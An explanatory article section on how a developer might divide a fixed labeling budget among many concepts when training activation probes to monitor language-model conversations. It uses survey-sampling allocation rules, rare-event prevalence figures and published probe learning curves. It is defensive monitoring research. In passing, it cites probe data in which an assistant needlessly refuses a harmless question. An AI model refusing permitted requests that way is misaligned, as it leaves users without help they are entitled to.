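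Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in one category, distorted value judgments that had actually taken hold. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 in 1.5 million, or one in 500,000, but that limit covers only cases the models could recognize from a transcript. The true rate could be far higher because, as the researchers point out, people may act on bad guidance without realizing it, or realize it later and never return to the chat.

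OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures in a similar range. The company estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages. Prevalence depends on the unit counted, so figures for messages or whole conversations don't translate directly into figures for passages of 100 to 250 tokens. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably.

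Ordinary users face these problems, and most of them fall between the running example's uncommon and dangerous concepts in frequency. Requests for help with weapons appear to be much rarer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic then had a model check every human turn in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

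Sixty-two transcripts in 133 million exchanges is about one transcript per 2 million exchanges. This rate is rough because a transcript can contain many exchanges. If the average were ten, the rate would be about one transcript in 200,000. Contractors doing paid work may also behave differently from customers, and The Next Web doesn't report how many dangerous transcripts the model missed. Still, Anthropic could find these cases only because it checked every exchange. At a tenth of a cent per exchange, checking them all would cost about $133,000, which is feasible for one kind of danger but not for 1,000 concepts checked separately.

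The running example's prevalence of 1 in 100,000 is thus realistic for the most dangerous concepts, and may be too high. At 1 in 2 million, the pool of 10 million passages would contain about five positives. A developer who used the entire budget of a million labels on randomly chosen passages for that one concept would miss all five about 60 percent of the time.

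## How should labels be divided among concepts?

A developer could move labels from common concepts to dangerous ones, since 1,000 random labels will almost never turn up a dangerous concept. Survey statisticians have been developing rules since the 1920s for a similar problem, how to divide a fixed number of interviews among regions. A developer can use these rules to calculate the best division of labels for a given goal. The same arithmetic shows that no division of a million random labels will find enough positive examples of the rarest concepts.

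### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Statisticians often split a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) compares ways to divide a sample of 112 apartments among 14 Finnish districts that had 9,815 apartments for sale. Equal allocation takes 8 from each district. Proportional allocation bases each district's sample size on its number of apartments for sale, so it takes 7 from Helsinki, which had 621, and 14 from the Lahti-Tampere district, which had 1,333.

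Neyman allocation also takes into account how much the apartments within a district differ from one another:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + … + N_H S_H)

Here n is the total sample size, n_h is the sample size from stratum h, N_h is the number of units in that stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of their values. If all the apartments in a district had the same price, sampling one would be enough to learn it. Keto and Pahkinen treated the prices as unknown and used floor area instead. Floor area varies more than twice as much in Helsinki as in Lahti-Tampere, so Neyman allocation gives Helsinki 16 apartments and Lahti-Tampere 14.

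For a fixed sample size, this division gives the most accurate estimate of the total over all strata. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the version for strata with different costs per unit C_h:

n_h ∝ N_h S_h / √C_h

If observations cost four times as much in one stratum, the best plan is to take half as many there as otherwise, and so spend twice as much on them, relative to the other strata.

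Keto and Pahkinen's Neyman allocation is for surveys that estimate a single total, whereas each concept has its own target, and a good probe for gardening can't make up for a bad one for poisons. The size N_h also drops out of the formula, because each concept's column in the table has the same 10 million cells. The developer must therefore decide how much an error on each concept matters before using any formula to divide the labels.

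### Absolute error or relative error

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the prevalence p_c of every concept c from n_c random labels. The variance of each estimate is p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c. If w_c is the weight on an error for concept c, the developer can minimize the weighted sum

Σ w_c² p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c

while keeping the total number of labels at B. One more label for concept c lowers the sum by

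w_c² p_c(1 − p_c) / (n_c(n_c + 1))

At the best division, this gain is nearly the same for every concept. Otherwise, the developer could improve the result by moving a label from a concept with a small gain to one with a large gain. For large samples, n_c(n_c + 1) is close to n_c², so w_c√(p_c(1 − p_c))/n_c must be the same for all concepts. This gives

n_c = B × w_c√(p_c(1 − p_c)) / Σ w_k√(p_k(1 − p_k))

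where the sum runs over all concepts k. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that buying labels one at a time, always where the gain is largest, also produces the best division in whole numbers.

With equal weights, the developer minimizes absolute error. An error of 0.1 percentage points then counts the same for a concept found in 1 percent of passages as for one found in 0.001 percent. With w_c = 1/p_c, the developer minimizes relative error, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for both. Applied to the running example's budget of 1 million labels, the formula gives:

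| Goal | Labels per common concept | Labels per uncommon concept | Labels per dangerous concept | Average positives per dangerous concept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest absolute error | 1,077 | 342 | 34 | 0.0003 |
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Smallest relative error | 665 | 2,113 | 21,136 | 0.2 |

The allocation in the first row puts little of the budget into the dangerous concepts because their prevalence is already known to be tiny. Guessing zero for each would be off by only 0.001 percentage points. That error is acceptable in a statistical summary of the pool, but a guess of zero is useless for building an alarm.

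Minimizing relative error gives each dangerous concept more than 600 times as many labels, but there is an 81 percent chance that all 21,136 answers for a given concept are "no". If one answer is "yes", the estimated prevalence will be nearly five times too high.

Even if the developer spent the entire budget on the ten dangerous concepts and none on the other 990, each dangerous concept would get 100,000 labels and only one positive on average. About a third of the ten would have no positives. Dividing random labels differently therefore can't give the rarest concepts enough positives. The developer has to draw passages that are more likely than average to be positive.

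Expensive labels make this harder. Suppose only experts can judge the ten dangerous concepts, and each of their labels costs 25 times the normal price. With the cost-adjusted formula and the relative-error goal, those concepts' share of the budget rises from 21 to 57 percent, but each gets only about 2,300 labels instead of 21,136.

These calculations are for estimating prevalence. How much a probe improves with each label depends instead on its learning curve. The number of positives matters for both.

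### Compromises from survey practice

Power allocation, which the statistician M. D. Bankier proposed in 1988, provides a range of compromises between the two goals. As Keto and Pahkinen describe it, the sample from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's total raised to a power q, multiplied by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a concept, the total is the number of positives and the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). The rule becomes

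n_c ∝ p_c^q × √((1 − p_c)/p_c)

The formula gives the absolute-error division when q is 1 and the relative-error division when q is 0. Keto and Pahkinen used the midpoint, q = 1/2, where the formula reduces to √(1 − p_c). This value is almost the same for every rare concept, so equal division is a compromise between the two goals.

A developer can also average two divisions. Keto and Pahkinen describe a method by Costa, Satorra and Ventura that takes a weighted average of equal and proportional allocation. A developer could similarly distribute half the labels equally and the other half to minimize relative error, which would give every concept at least 500 labels. This also limits the harm from choosing the wrong goal, because every concept gets at least half as many labels as it would under either division alone, so the weighted sum of variances can at most double.

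The cost of a poor division can be calculated exactly. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, gives a formula for two classes of examples, and the same algebra works for any number of concepts:

variance with shares a_c / smallest possible variance = Σ (a*_c)² / a_c

Here a_c is the share of labels that concept c receives, and a*_c is its best share. A ratio of 2 means the developer would need twice as many labels to do as well as the best division.

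| Division | Labels per dangerous concept | Ratio if absolute error matters | Ratio if relative error matters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest absolute error | 34 | 1.00 | 132 |
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| Power allocation with q = 1/4 | 5,058 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Half equal, half smallest relative error | 11,068 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Smallest relative error | 21,136 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

A developer who minimizes relative error but turns out to care about absolute error needs 57 percent more labels, while one who makes the opposite mistake needs 132 times as many. The half-and-half mixture requires at most 26 percent more labels for either goal.

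In *Multipurpose sample designs*, Kish (1988) argued that compromises between many purposes are feasible "because most optima are very flat", meaning that moderate departures from the best division do little harm. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* reports a theorem to the same effect for mixtures of proportional and Neyman allocation. The half-and-half mixture fits this pattern, but the ratio of 132 shows that some reasonable-looking divisions are far outside the flat region.

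Divisions that give similar errors for a total can also give very different errors for its parts. Keto and Pahkinen tested eight ways of dividing a sample, drawing 1,500 samples with each. The typical error for the total price of all apartments was between 5.9 and 6.6 percent for every division, but for Helsinki alone it ranged from 12.7 to 23.2 percent.

### Minimum samples and error limits

Surveys often guarantee each stratum a minimum sample. The R function *bethel* sets the default minimum at two, because variation within a stratum can't be estimated from one observation. For a rare concept, two labels are almost useless, since both will almost certainly be negative. A useful minimum would count only positive labels, but using inverse sampling, which means labeling examples until enough positives turn up, to find ten for every concept would take about 12 times the budget.

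An alternative is to set an error limit for every target and find the cheapest sample that meets them all. *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys* (Bethel, 1989) gave an algorithm for doing this in surveys that estimate many quantities from the same interviews. *More with Less* (Tam, 2026) applied it to a simulated population of a million people in ten regions. The three targets were the employment rate, the unemployment rate and hours worked, with limits on relative error of 3 percent nationally and 8 percent in each region.

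To meet the national error limits, Neyman allocation required 768 people for employment, which had a rate of about 62 percent, and 68,697 for unemployment, which had a rate of about 4 percent. A common shortcut is to calculate a separate Neyman allocation for each target and use the largest sample size in each stratum. In Tam's simulation, this shortcut still left an unemployment error of 13.5 percent in the worst region, because the allocation had minimized the national error. Bethel's method met every limit with 91,308 people.

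In the running example, each label concerns only one concept, so the developer can calculate each concept's sample size separately. Limiting the relative standard error to 20 percent for all 1,000 concepts takes 29.5 million labels, 25 million of them for the ten dangerous concepts. Bethel's paper also derives how much more sampling is needed to tighten each limit. Here, lowering a limit from 20 to 19.8 percent takes about 50 more labels for a common concept and 50,000 more for a dangerous one.

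With only a million labels, the developer could instead use a minimax rule, which makes the largest relative error as small as possible by giving every concept the same relative error. Each common concept would get 84 labels and each dangerous concept 84,817, with an average of about 0.85 positives per concept. The typical error would exceed 100 percent for every concept on the list, so the rule would increase the error on common concepts without making the dangerous ones usable.

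If the developer excluded the ten dangerous concepts from the random sample, the same rule would yield 5.6 positives for each of the other 990, and relative errors would fall to about 42 percent. It therefore makes sense to apply a minimax rule only to concepts for which random sampling can find enough positives, and to set aside a separate budget to search for examples of the others.

Surveys can also use smaller samples by borrowing information from similar groups. Tam cut the sample from 91,308 to 18,262 with a hierarchical model, which pulls each region's estimate toward the value expected from the other regions. According to the model, the estimates still met the limits on relative error, but in one sample the unemployment estimate for one region was off by 43 percent because that region differed from the general pattern. A rare dangerous concept is likely to differ from the general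 pattern too, so borrowing from common concepts could produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong.

### Weights for harm

The weights w_c can also express how serious it is to misjudge a concept. If the developer counts cases, w_c is the harm per case. Every division implies such weights, even if nobody has stated them. Minimizing absolute error treats a case of making a poison as just as serious as a case of gardening. Equal division is best if a dangerous case is about 31 times as serious as a common one, and minimizing relative error is best if it is 1,000 times as serious.

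A ratio of 1,000 may be too low for some concepts, because a missed conversation about nerve agents could contribute to many deaths, while one about roses has almost no consequences. If the developer raises the ratio to 10,000 for all ten dangerous concepts and leaves the other weights unchanged, each dangerous concept gets about 72,800 labels, and together they take 73 percent of the budget. The average number of positives per dangerous concept rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

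Compared with the relative-error division, this division gives the developer about 4,000 fewer positives for the common and uncommon concepts and about five more for the dangerous ones. A high harm weight may still be justified, but random sampling is a poor way to act on it. The same weights are much more useful when the developer has a search method that finds positives at a reasonable rate.

Survey statisticians have set priorities mostly by size. Molefe and Clark's *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes a method by Longford that weights each area's squared error by its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. If a concept's size were its number of positives, this weighting would never favor a rare concept over a common one, however harmful the rare one was. Accounting for harm requires a separate judgment about what could happen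 if the monitor missed a case.

Nobody can estimate such harms precisely, but moderate mistakes matter little. Suppose the correct ratio between dangerous and common cases is 10,000 and the developer uses 5,000 or 20,000 instead. By Singh's formula, either mistake requires about 10 percent more labels. If the weights for one group of concepts are all wrong by a factor of two, the increase can't exceed 12.5 percent, whatever the group's share. But an error by a factor of ten would require 2.6 times as many labels in this example. A few broad levels of harm are therefore enough, and distinctions as fine as a 6 versus a 7 aren't worth debating.

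If the goal is a small relative error, mistakes about prevalence matter less than mistakes about harm, because the number of labels depends on the square root of prevalence. If a concept is 20 times rarer than the developer believes, its best allocation relative to the other concepts is about 4.5 times what the developer would calculate.

There is a reasonable case against favoring dangerous concepts too strongly. The developer may have chosen them badly, and ordinary concepts, such as those in chemistry, may help detect dangers that nobody listed. Uneven weights also make it easy to justify almost any division after the fact. Equal weights don't avoid these problems, because they are also a judgment about harm. Kish preferred stating the purposes of a survey openly to "hiding behind some artificially picked single purpose". Morikawa and colleagues warn that minimizing the error of one average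 can leave little budget for groups that matter for safety. They recommend setting minimum quotas, publishing label counts for each group, and choosing measures in advance. For concept labels, choosing in advance means fixing the harm levels before seeing which probes work well.

### When the prevalence is unknown

The formulas so far assume that the developer knows each p_c, but estimating p_c is one reason to buy labels. The usual solution is a two-stage design. The developer first labels a small pilot sample for every concept, then uses the results to divide the remaining labels.

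Suppose the pilot has 100 labels per concept, a tenth of the budget. On average, it would contain no positives for about 330 of the 900 common concepts and 81 of the 90 uncommon ones, and it would almost certainly contain none for any of the ten dangerous ones. The estimated prevalence of these concepts would be zero, and so would the estimated variance. The absolute-error formula would then give them no further labels, and without those the developer can't discover the mistake. With relative-error weights, the allocation can't be calculated, because 1/p_c is infinite.

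Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, faced the same question when measuring how often language models solve benchmark problems. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each problem several times. Problems solved about half the time need the most attempts. They collected 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems from six models, then used those answers to simulate smaller evaluations that divided the attempts differently among problems.

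Dividing attempts among problems based on the raw pilot results reduced the variance of the final score by only 5.7 to 8.5 percent compared with equal division, even though the researchers chose the best pilot size in hindsight. Problems with only failures or only successes in the pilot typically received just one more attempt, even if their true variance was positive.

Shen and colleagues got better results by pooling information across problems. Their model assumes that success rates vary around a common average. It uses the whole pilot to estimate that average and the spread around it, and then combines them with the results for each problem. For a concept with S positives in m pilot labels, the expected variance would be

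(ξκ + S)((1 − ξ)κ + m − S) / ((κ + m)(κ + m + 1))

where ξ is the average prevalence and κ is larger when concepts are more alike. In practice, the model averages this expression over plausible values of ξ and κ. To see the effect, take ξ = 0.9 percent, roughly the average in the running example, and κ = 10. A concept with no positives in 100 pilot labels has an expected variance of about 0.0008. Under equal weights, it gets 29 percent as many further labels as a concept with one positive, instead of none.

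Compared with equal division, this method reduced variance by 12.8 percent at 8 attempts per problem and by 33.6 percent at 64. Knowing the success rates exactly would have reduced it by about 60 percent. The researchers fixed the pilot's weight in the combined estimate before collecting any answers, so that chance results in the pilot would not bias the final score.

Pooling would keep dangerous concepts from losing all their labels, but it wouldn't distinguish them from common concepts whose pilot counts were low by chance. In the example, the model would estimate a prevalence of about 1 in 1,200 for both. That estimate is 80 times too high for a dangerous concept, so a relative-error division would give it too few labels. The developer could reduce this error by pooling the dangerous concepts separately and starting from outside evidence about how rare they are.

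### TS-Neyman

Morikawa and colleagues avoid relying on a single pilot by revising the division after every label. Their method, TS-Neyman, works as follows:

1. Label at least two examples from every stratum.
2. For each stratum, calculate a range of plausible variances from the labels so far.
3. Draw one variance at random from each range.
4. Calculate how much one more label would reduce the final error in each stratum if the drawn variances were correct.
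5. Buy a label where this reduction is largest, update the range for that stratum and return to step 3.

A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method sometimes draws a high value and labels more examples from that stratum. These extra labels can correct an early variance estimate that was too low by chance. For concepts with separate targets, the weight w_c would replace the stratum's size.

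In a simulated model evaluation with five strata, error rates ranged from 2 percent in the largest stratum to 35 percent in the smallest. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was at most about 15 percent larger than that of the best possible division, and equal division's was 36 to 49 percent larger. A two-stage design that used the pilot's variance estimates without adjustment had up to 38 times the mean squared error of the best division. A greedy method, which always labels the stratum with the largest estimated gain and never draws variances at random, had up to 79 times the mean squared error. These last two methods tend to assign too few labels to strata whose first few labels happen to agree. Two labeled examples from a stratum with a 2 percent error rate will contain no model errors 96 percent of the time.

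The same pattern appeared in a dataset of online comments divided into strata by a classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the best division assigned 703 to the fifth of the comments where the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman assigned 695 on average, equal division 408 and the greedy method 1,506. The greedy method's error was 1.8 times that of the best division with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. Equal division's error was never more than 21 percent higher than that of the best division, so it is a safe choice for a developer who can't update the division continuously.

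Shen and colleagues later adapted TS-Neyman to their benchmark problems. Their pooled method had a lower average error than TS-Neyman at every budget they tried, even after they tuned TS-Neyman in hindsight. This suggests that sharing information across tasks works better than treating each one separately, at least when the tasks resemble one another.

Neither method has been shown to work for events as rare as the dangerous concepts. The lowest error rate in Morikawa and colleagues' tests was 2 percent, or 2,000 times the prevalence of a dangerous concept in the running example. For such a concept, the range of plausible variances would depend mostly on the starting assumptions. With equal weights and one of the settings they tried, a dangerous concept whose labels had all been negative would receive roughly 400 of the million labels, over ten times the 34 it would get if its prevalence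 were known but still far too few to find a positive.

### Dividing a training set between positives and negatives

Once a developer has found some positives, they also have to decide how many negatives to train on. Singh studied this question for classifiers that give more weight to the rare class during training. A common choice is to multiply the penalty on each positive by N₀/N₁, where N₀ is the number of negatives and N₁ the number of positives. With 99 negatives for every positive, a mistake on a positive counts 99 times as much as a mistake on a negative.

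Suppose the developer wants to estimate the total weighted penalty from a smaller set of examples. Neyman allocation makes the number of examples from each class proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its penalties. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations for positives and negatives before weighting. The two products are

- positives: N₁ × (N₀/N₁) × σ₁ = N₀σ₁
- negatives: N₀ × σ₀

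The class sizes cancel, so the best ratio of positives to negatives is σ₁/σ₀, no matter how rare the concept is. If the penalties vary equally in both classes, half the training set should be positives. For a prevalence of π, the variance is then smaller than in a proportional sample by a factor of 1/(4π(1 − π)). If there are enough positives to fill half the training set, this factor is about 25 for a common concept and 25,000 for a dangerous one.

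Singh tested this on forecasts of when a statistical test would flag a stock's price as growing explosively. Positives made up 0.4 to 1.4 percent of the examples, depending on how far ahead the classifier was forecasting. For ten-day forecasts, balanced subsets gave more accurate rankings than the full training set at all five subset sizes, and training was 2.4 to 3.1 times faster. The theory also predicted that balancing would help most with the rarest events, but it had no clear benefit for those. About half of the ten-day improvement came from one of the five test periods, in which the classifier trained on all the data ranked the stocks in almost reverse order. Singh doesn't consider any of the improvements statistically confirmed.

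The result applies to examples whose class is already known, so it doesn't help a developer choose which unlabeled passages to label. It also assumes that positives and negatives share a limited number of places in the training set. For a rare concept, negatives can be collected with almost no labeling. A developer who assumed that none of 10,000 random passages contained a given dangerous concept would make 0.1 mistakes on average. Nearly all of a dangerous concept's labels should therefore go to passages with a realistic chance of being positive, rather than to confirming those negatives.

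## How many labels does a concept need?

The number of labels a concept needs depends on whether they are used to estimate its prevalence or to train a probe. The relative error of a prevalence estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, whatever the concept. A probe's performance usually rises quickly with the first examples and then levels off, much sooner for some concepts than for others.

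### Learning curves for three concepts

A learning curve shows how well a probe performs after training on different numbers of examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured such curves for three concepts:

- high-stakes: much depends on how the situation turns out
- harmful: the assistant's reply could hurt someone
- instruction: the assistant's reply does what the user asked

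Four language models wrote the training conversations, which were half positives and half negatives. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for most sizes, and tested them on 14 sets containing 6,462 conversations in total. Most results are for activations from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Three smaller models served as a check.

The performance measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Checkervarty fitted each curve with the formula

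A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the AUC at the bottom of the curve, U is the AUC the curve approaches as n grows, and k sets the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement, because the fraction equals (U − L)/2 when n = m.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
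|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test sets | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Median half-gain size | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| AUC lost by training on 80 examples instead of 590 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.08–0.21 |

The counts include both classes, so a half-gain size of 22 means 11 positives and 11 negatives. The last row is for Gemma, with training conversations written from detailed instructions. For the first two concepts, a probe gets most of its gain from 80 examples. An instruction probe needs several hundred, and two of its four curves were still rising at 590.

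Differences between test sets, mainly in which concept they belonged to, explained 42 to 45 percent of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The model that wrote the examples, the model being probed and the level of detail in the writing instructions together explained less than 10 percent. Individual estimates of half-gain size are rough. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95 percent interval spans more than a factor of ten, wider than the sevenfold gap between the concepts. The evidence for that gap is the difference in medians and the fact that the concepts fell in the same order with real examples.

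Extra examples can't raise the level U. Instruction probes on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, barely improved with any amount of data. On Gemma, varying the instructions for writing the examples changed the final AUC on one test set by up to 0.23, but usually changed the half-gain size by less than a factor of 1.2. When a curve has flattened at a poor level, a developer should spend the money on improving the examples instead of adding more.

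### Transfer between kinds of example

Instruction following might need more data simply because it is harder to recognize. Checkervarty tested this by treating each test set as one kind of conversation. The instruction concept has six kinds, including one where the assistant refuses a harmless question for no reason and another where it answers the previous question again instead of the new one.

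For each kind of example, Checkervarty trained probes on that kind alone, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind, then tested all of them on that kind. Checkervarty also measured transfer directly by training a probe on one kind and scoring it on the others.

| Median result (generated examples / real examples) | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
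| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the own kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUC on the other kinds | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

The first row is nearly the same for all three concepts, so a single kind of instruction failure is only slightly harder to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation. The concepts differ more when the kinds are mixed. A medical transcript helps a probe recognize a high-stakes conversation with a chatbot, but a needless refusal barely helps it recognize a stale answer. Probes trained on real refusals performed close to chance on all the other instruction kinds. If no kind helps with another, only one example in six is useful for any given kind, so the mixture must be about six times as large as a set with only one kind. Checkervarty attributes 79 percent of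 the gap between instruction and the other two concepts to this effect with generated examples, and 66 percent with real ones.

The finding leads to a rough way of budgeting for a new concept. The developer lists its K kinds, collects some examples of each and measures T, the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest. The mixture then needs about R times as many examples as a single kind does:

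R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). For instruction with real examples, R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41, or about 5.1. Multiplying by 17 gives a half-gain size of 87, close to the measured 75. With generated examples, the rule gives about 33, but the measured value is 117. Generated examples of different kinds probably resemble one another more than real ones do, which makes transfer look better than it is. This is a problem for dangerous concepts, because a developer may have only generated examples at first.

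The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It ranks concepts well but can't rank the kinds within a concept. Checkervarty also tried 118 other ways to predict half-gain size from the test data alone, and none passed all the checks set for them.

Three concepts are a small sample for planning 1,000, but the result still gives a reason not to rely on a concept's name to estimate how many labels it requires. "Making a poison" could cover lab protocols, questions about doses, and requests disguised as fiction. Twenty examples of lab protocols might be enough for the probe to recognize others like them, but teach it little about requests disguised as fiction.

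### Training with one to ten positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied how to train probes when positives are scarce but negatives are plentiful. They trained several types of probe to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers. For each task, one training set had equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the other had the same positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

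The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives for the five probe types with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags 1 percent of negatives.

| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
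| Spam text messages (training on emails) | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A simplified calculation shows why extra negatives help and why the help is limited. Suppose a probe separates the classes along the line between the average positive activation and the average negative one. If individual activations vary by σ² in some direction, the variance of the difference between the averages is

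σ² × (1/positives + 1/negatives)

With five positives and five negatives, this is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. In this model, if the two classes start out equal in size, adding unlimited negatives helps no more than doubling both classes. Extra negatives are still worth adding for a rare concept because they need almost no labeling.

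The extra emails trained the probes to recognize ordinary email, but this didn't reliably carry over to text messages. A developer should therefore draw negatives from the traffic that the probe will monitor.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, write new spam emails modeled on the real ones. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Expanding the set to 10 or 20 times its original size generally hurt performance, especially when GPT-4o-mini had very few real emails to imitate. Some synthetic emails were very similar to each other, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

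Checkervarty's probes, by contrast, often kept improving with hundreds of synthetic examples, probably because those examples were more varied. The generators worked from a definition of the concept, and in many runs from a description of every kind of example to include, while GPT-4o-mini worked from at most ten emails.

Neither task in the workshop paper resembles a dangerous concept. Spam is easy for a modern language model to detect, and the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. A probe for a subtle form of deception might need many more than ten positive examples, or might fail no matter how many it had.

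### What a few real labels add

Synthetic and real examples work well together. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on other sources, such as medical transcripts. Adding as few as 32 examples from the test source, 16 of each class, improved performance. Even with 256 such examples, probes that also had the synthetic data beat probes trained on the new examples alone. A reasonable plan is to start with synthetic examples and use the first real labels on text from the monitored system.

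A developer can also reduce the need for labels by naming the concept to the model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to each passage and trained a probe on the activation at the end of the combined text. They tested this on harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. The question improved the probes most when training examples were few. But the model has to process the passage again with the question attached, so the extra computation for monitoring is no longer negligible. For 1,000 concepts, the model can reuse its computation on the passage but must process 1,000 separate questions.

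Asking the model for its answer requires no training labels. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared this with probes on sentences from company reports and news that experts had labeled for environmental, social and governance topics. Across four models and three topics, the probe was at least as accurate as the model's own answer in 8 of 12 comparisons with 100 labels, and in 11 of 12 with 250. Below about 100 labels, a probe on an ordinary topic may be less accurate than a direct question, though it takes much less compute to run.

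### Dividing labels by marginal gain

Learning curves give a developer another way to divide a budget, by comparing what the next example would add for each concept. With the steepness k set to 1, the curve simplifies to

A(n) = L + (U − L) × n / (n + m)

One more example then adds about (U − L)m/(n + m)². As with prevalence estimates, the best division makes this gain, multiplied by the concept's weight w, equal for all concepts that receive any examples. This gives

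n + m ∝ √(w(U − L)m)

Suppose a high-stakes probe with half-gain size m = 22 and an instruction probe with m = 164 share 400 examples, with equal weights and equal possible gains. The two values of n + m, where n is the number of examples a probe gets, add up to 400 + 22 + 164 = 586. Dividing 586 in the ratio √22 to √164 gives 157 and 429. Subtracting each probe's m leaves 135 examples for the high-stakes probe and 265 for the instruction probe.

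| Division | High-stakes examples | Instruction examples | High-stakes gain achieved | Instruction gain achieved | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Equal marginal gain | 135 | 265 | 86% | 62% | 73.9% |
| Equal progress | 47 | 353 | 68% | 68% | 68.3% |

The best division is only slightly better than an equal one, which would need 9 percent more examples to reach the same average. So a sevenfold difference in half-gain size matters little here if the goal is average performance.

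The choice of goal matters more. With a small budget, the marginal-gain rule gives the first 38 examples to the high-stakes probe, because early examples improve it faster. A developer who wants every probe to reach a minimum standard should instead give most of the examples to the instruction probe, because reaching 80 percent of the possible gain takes 4m examples, which is 88 for high-stakes and 656 for instruction.

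So far, every example has cost the same. When examples for one concept cost c each, the rule becomes

n + m ∝ √(w(U − L)m/c)

For rare concepts, this is the largest cost. Suppose all 1,000 concepts in the running example have a half-gain size of 22, negatives are free, and the developer finds positives by random sampling. Each probe then needs 11 positives to reach half its gain.

| | Common (1 in 100) | Uncommon (1 in 1,000) | Dangerous (1 in 100,000) |
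|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels per positive | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Labels per concept for half the gain | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Labels for the whole group | 990,000 | 990,000 | 11,000,000 |

With a million labels and equal weights, the rule assigns every label to the common concepts, and all 900 of them reach about half their gain. The first label for a dangerous concept is worthwhile only if its probe has about 250 times the weight of a common one. The potential harm could justify that weight, but random sampling still wouldn't find enough positives. A dangerous concept with the same half-gain size as instruction following would need 82 positives, and the pool contains only 100.

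### Allocation by fitted curves

Several published methods estimate the value of further labels from data. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, dealt with groups of examples that they call slices, such as pictures of one type of clothing. Their method works in a loop:

1. Train models on random subsets of different sizes and measure the loss, or average penalty, on each slice.
2. Fit the curve loss = b × n^(−a) for each slice, with its own a and b.
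3. Find the purchase that minimizes the total predicted loss within the budget, plus a penalty for slices that remain worse than average.
4. Buy some of those examples, refit the curves and repeat.

On a dataset of clothing and handwritten digits, simpler ways of dividing the budget needed 15 to 100 percent more budget to reach the same loss. On clothing alone, versions that refitted the curves achieved a lower overall loss than a version that fitted them only once. The refitted versions acquired 1,239 to 1,495 examples for one category, while the version fitted once acquired 2,203.

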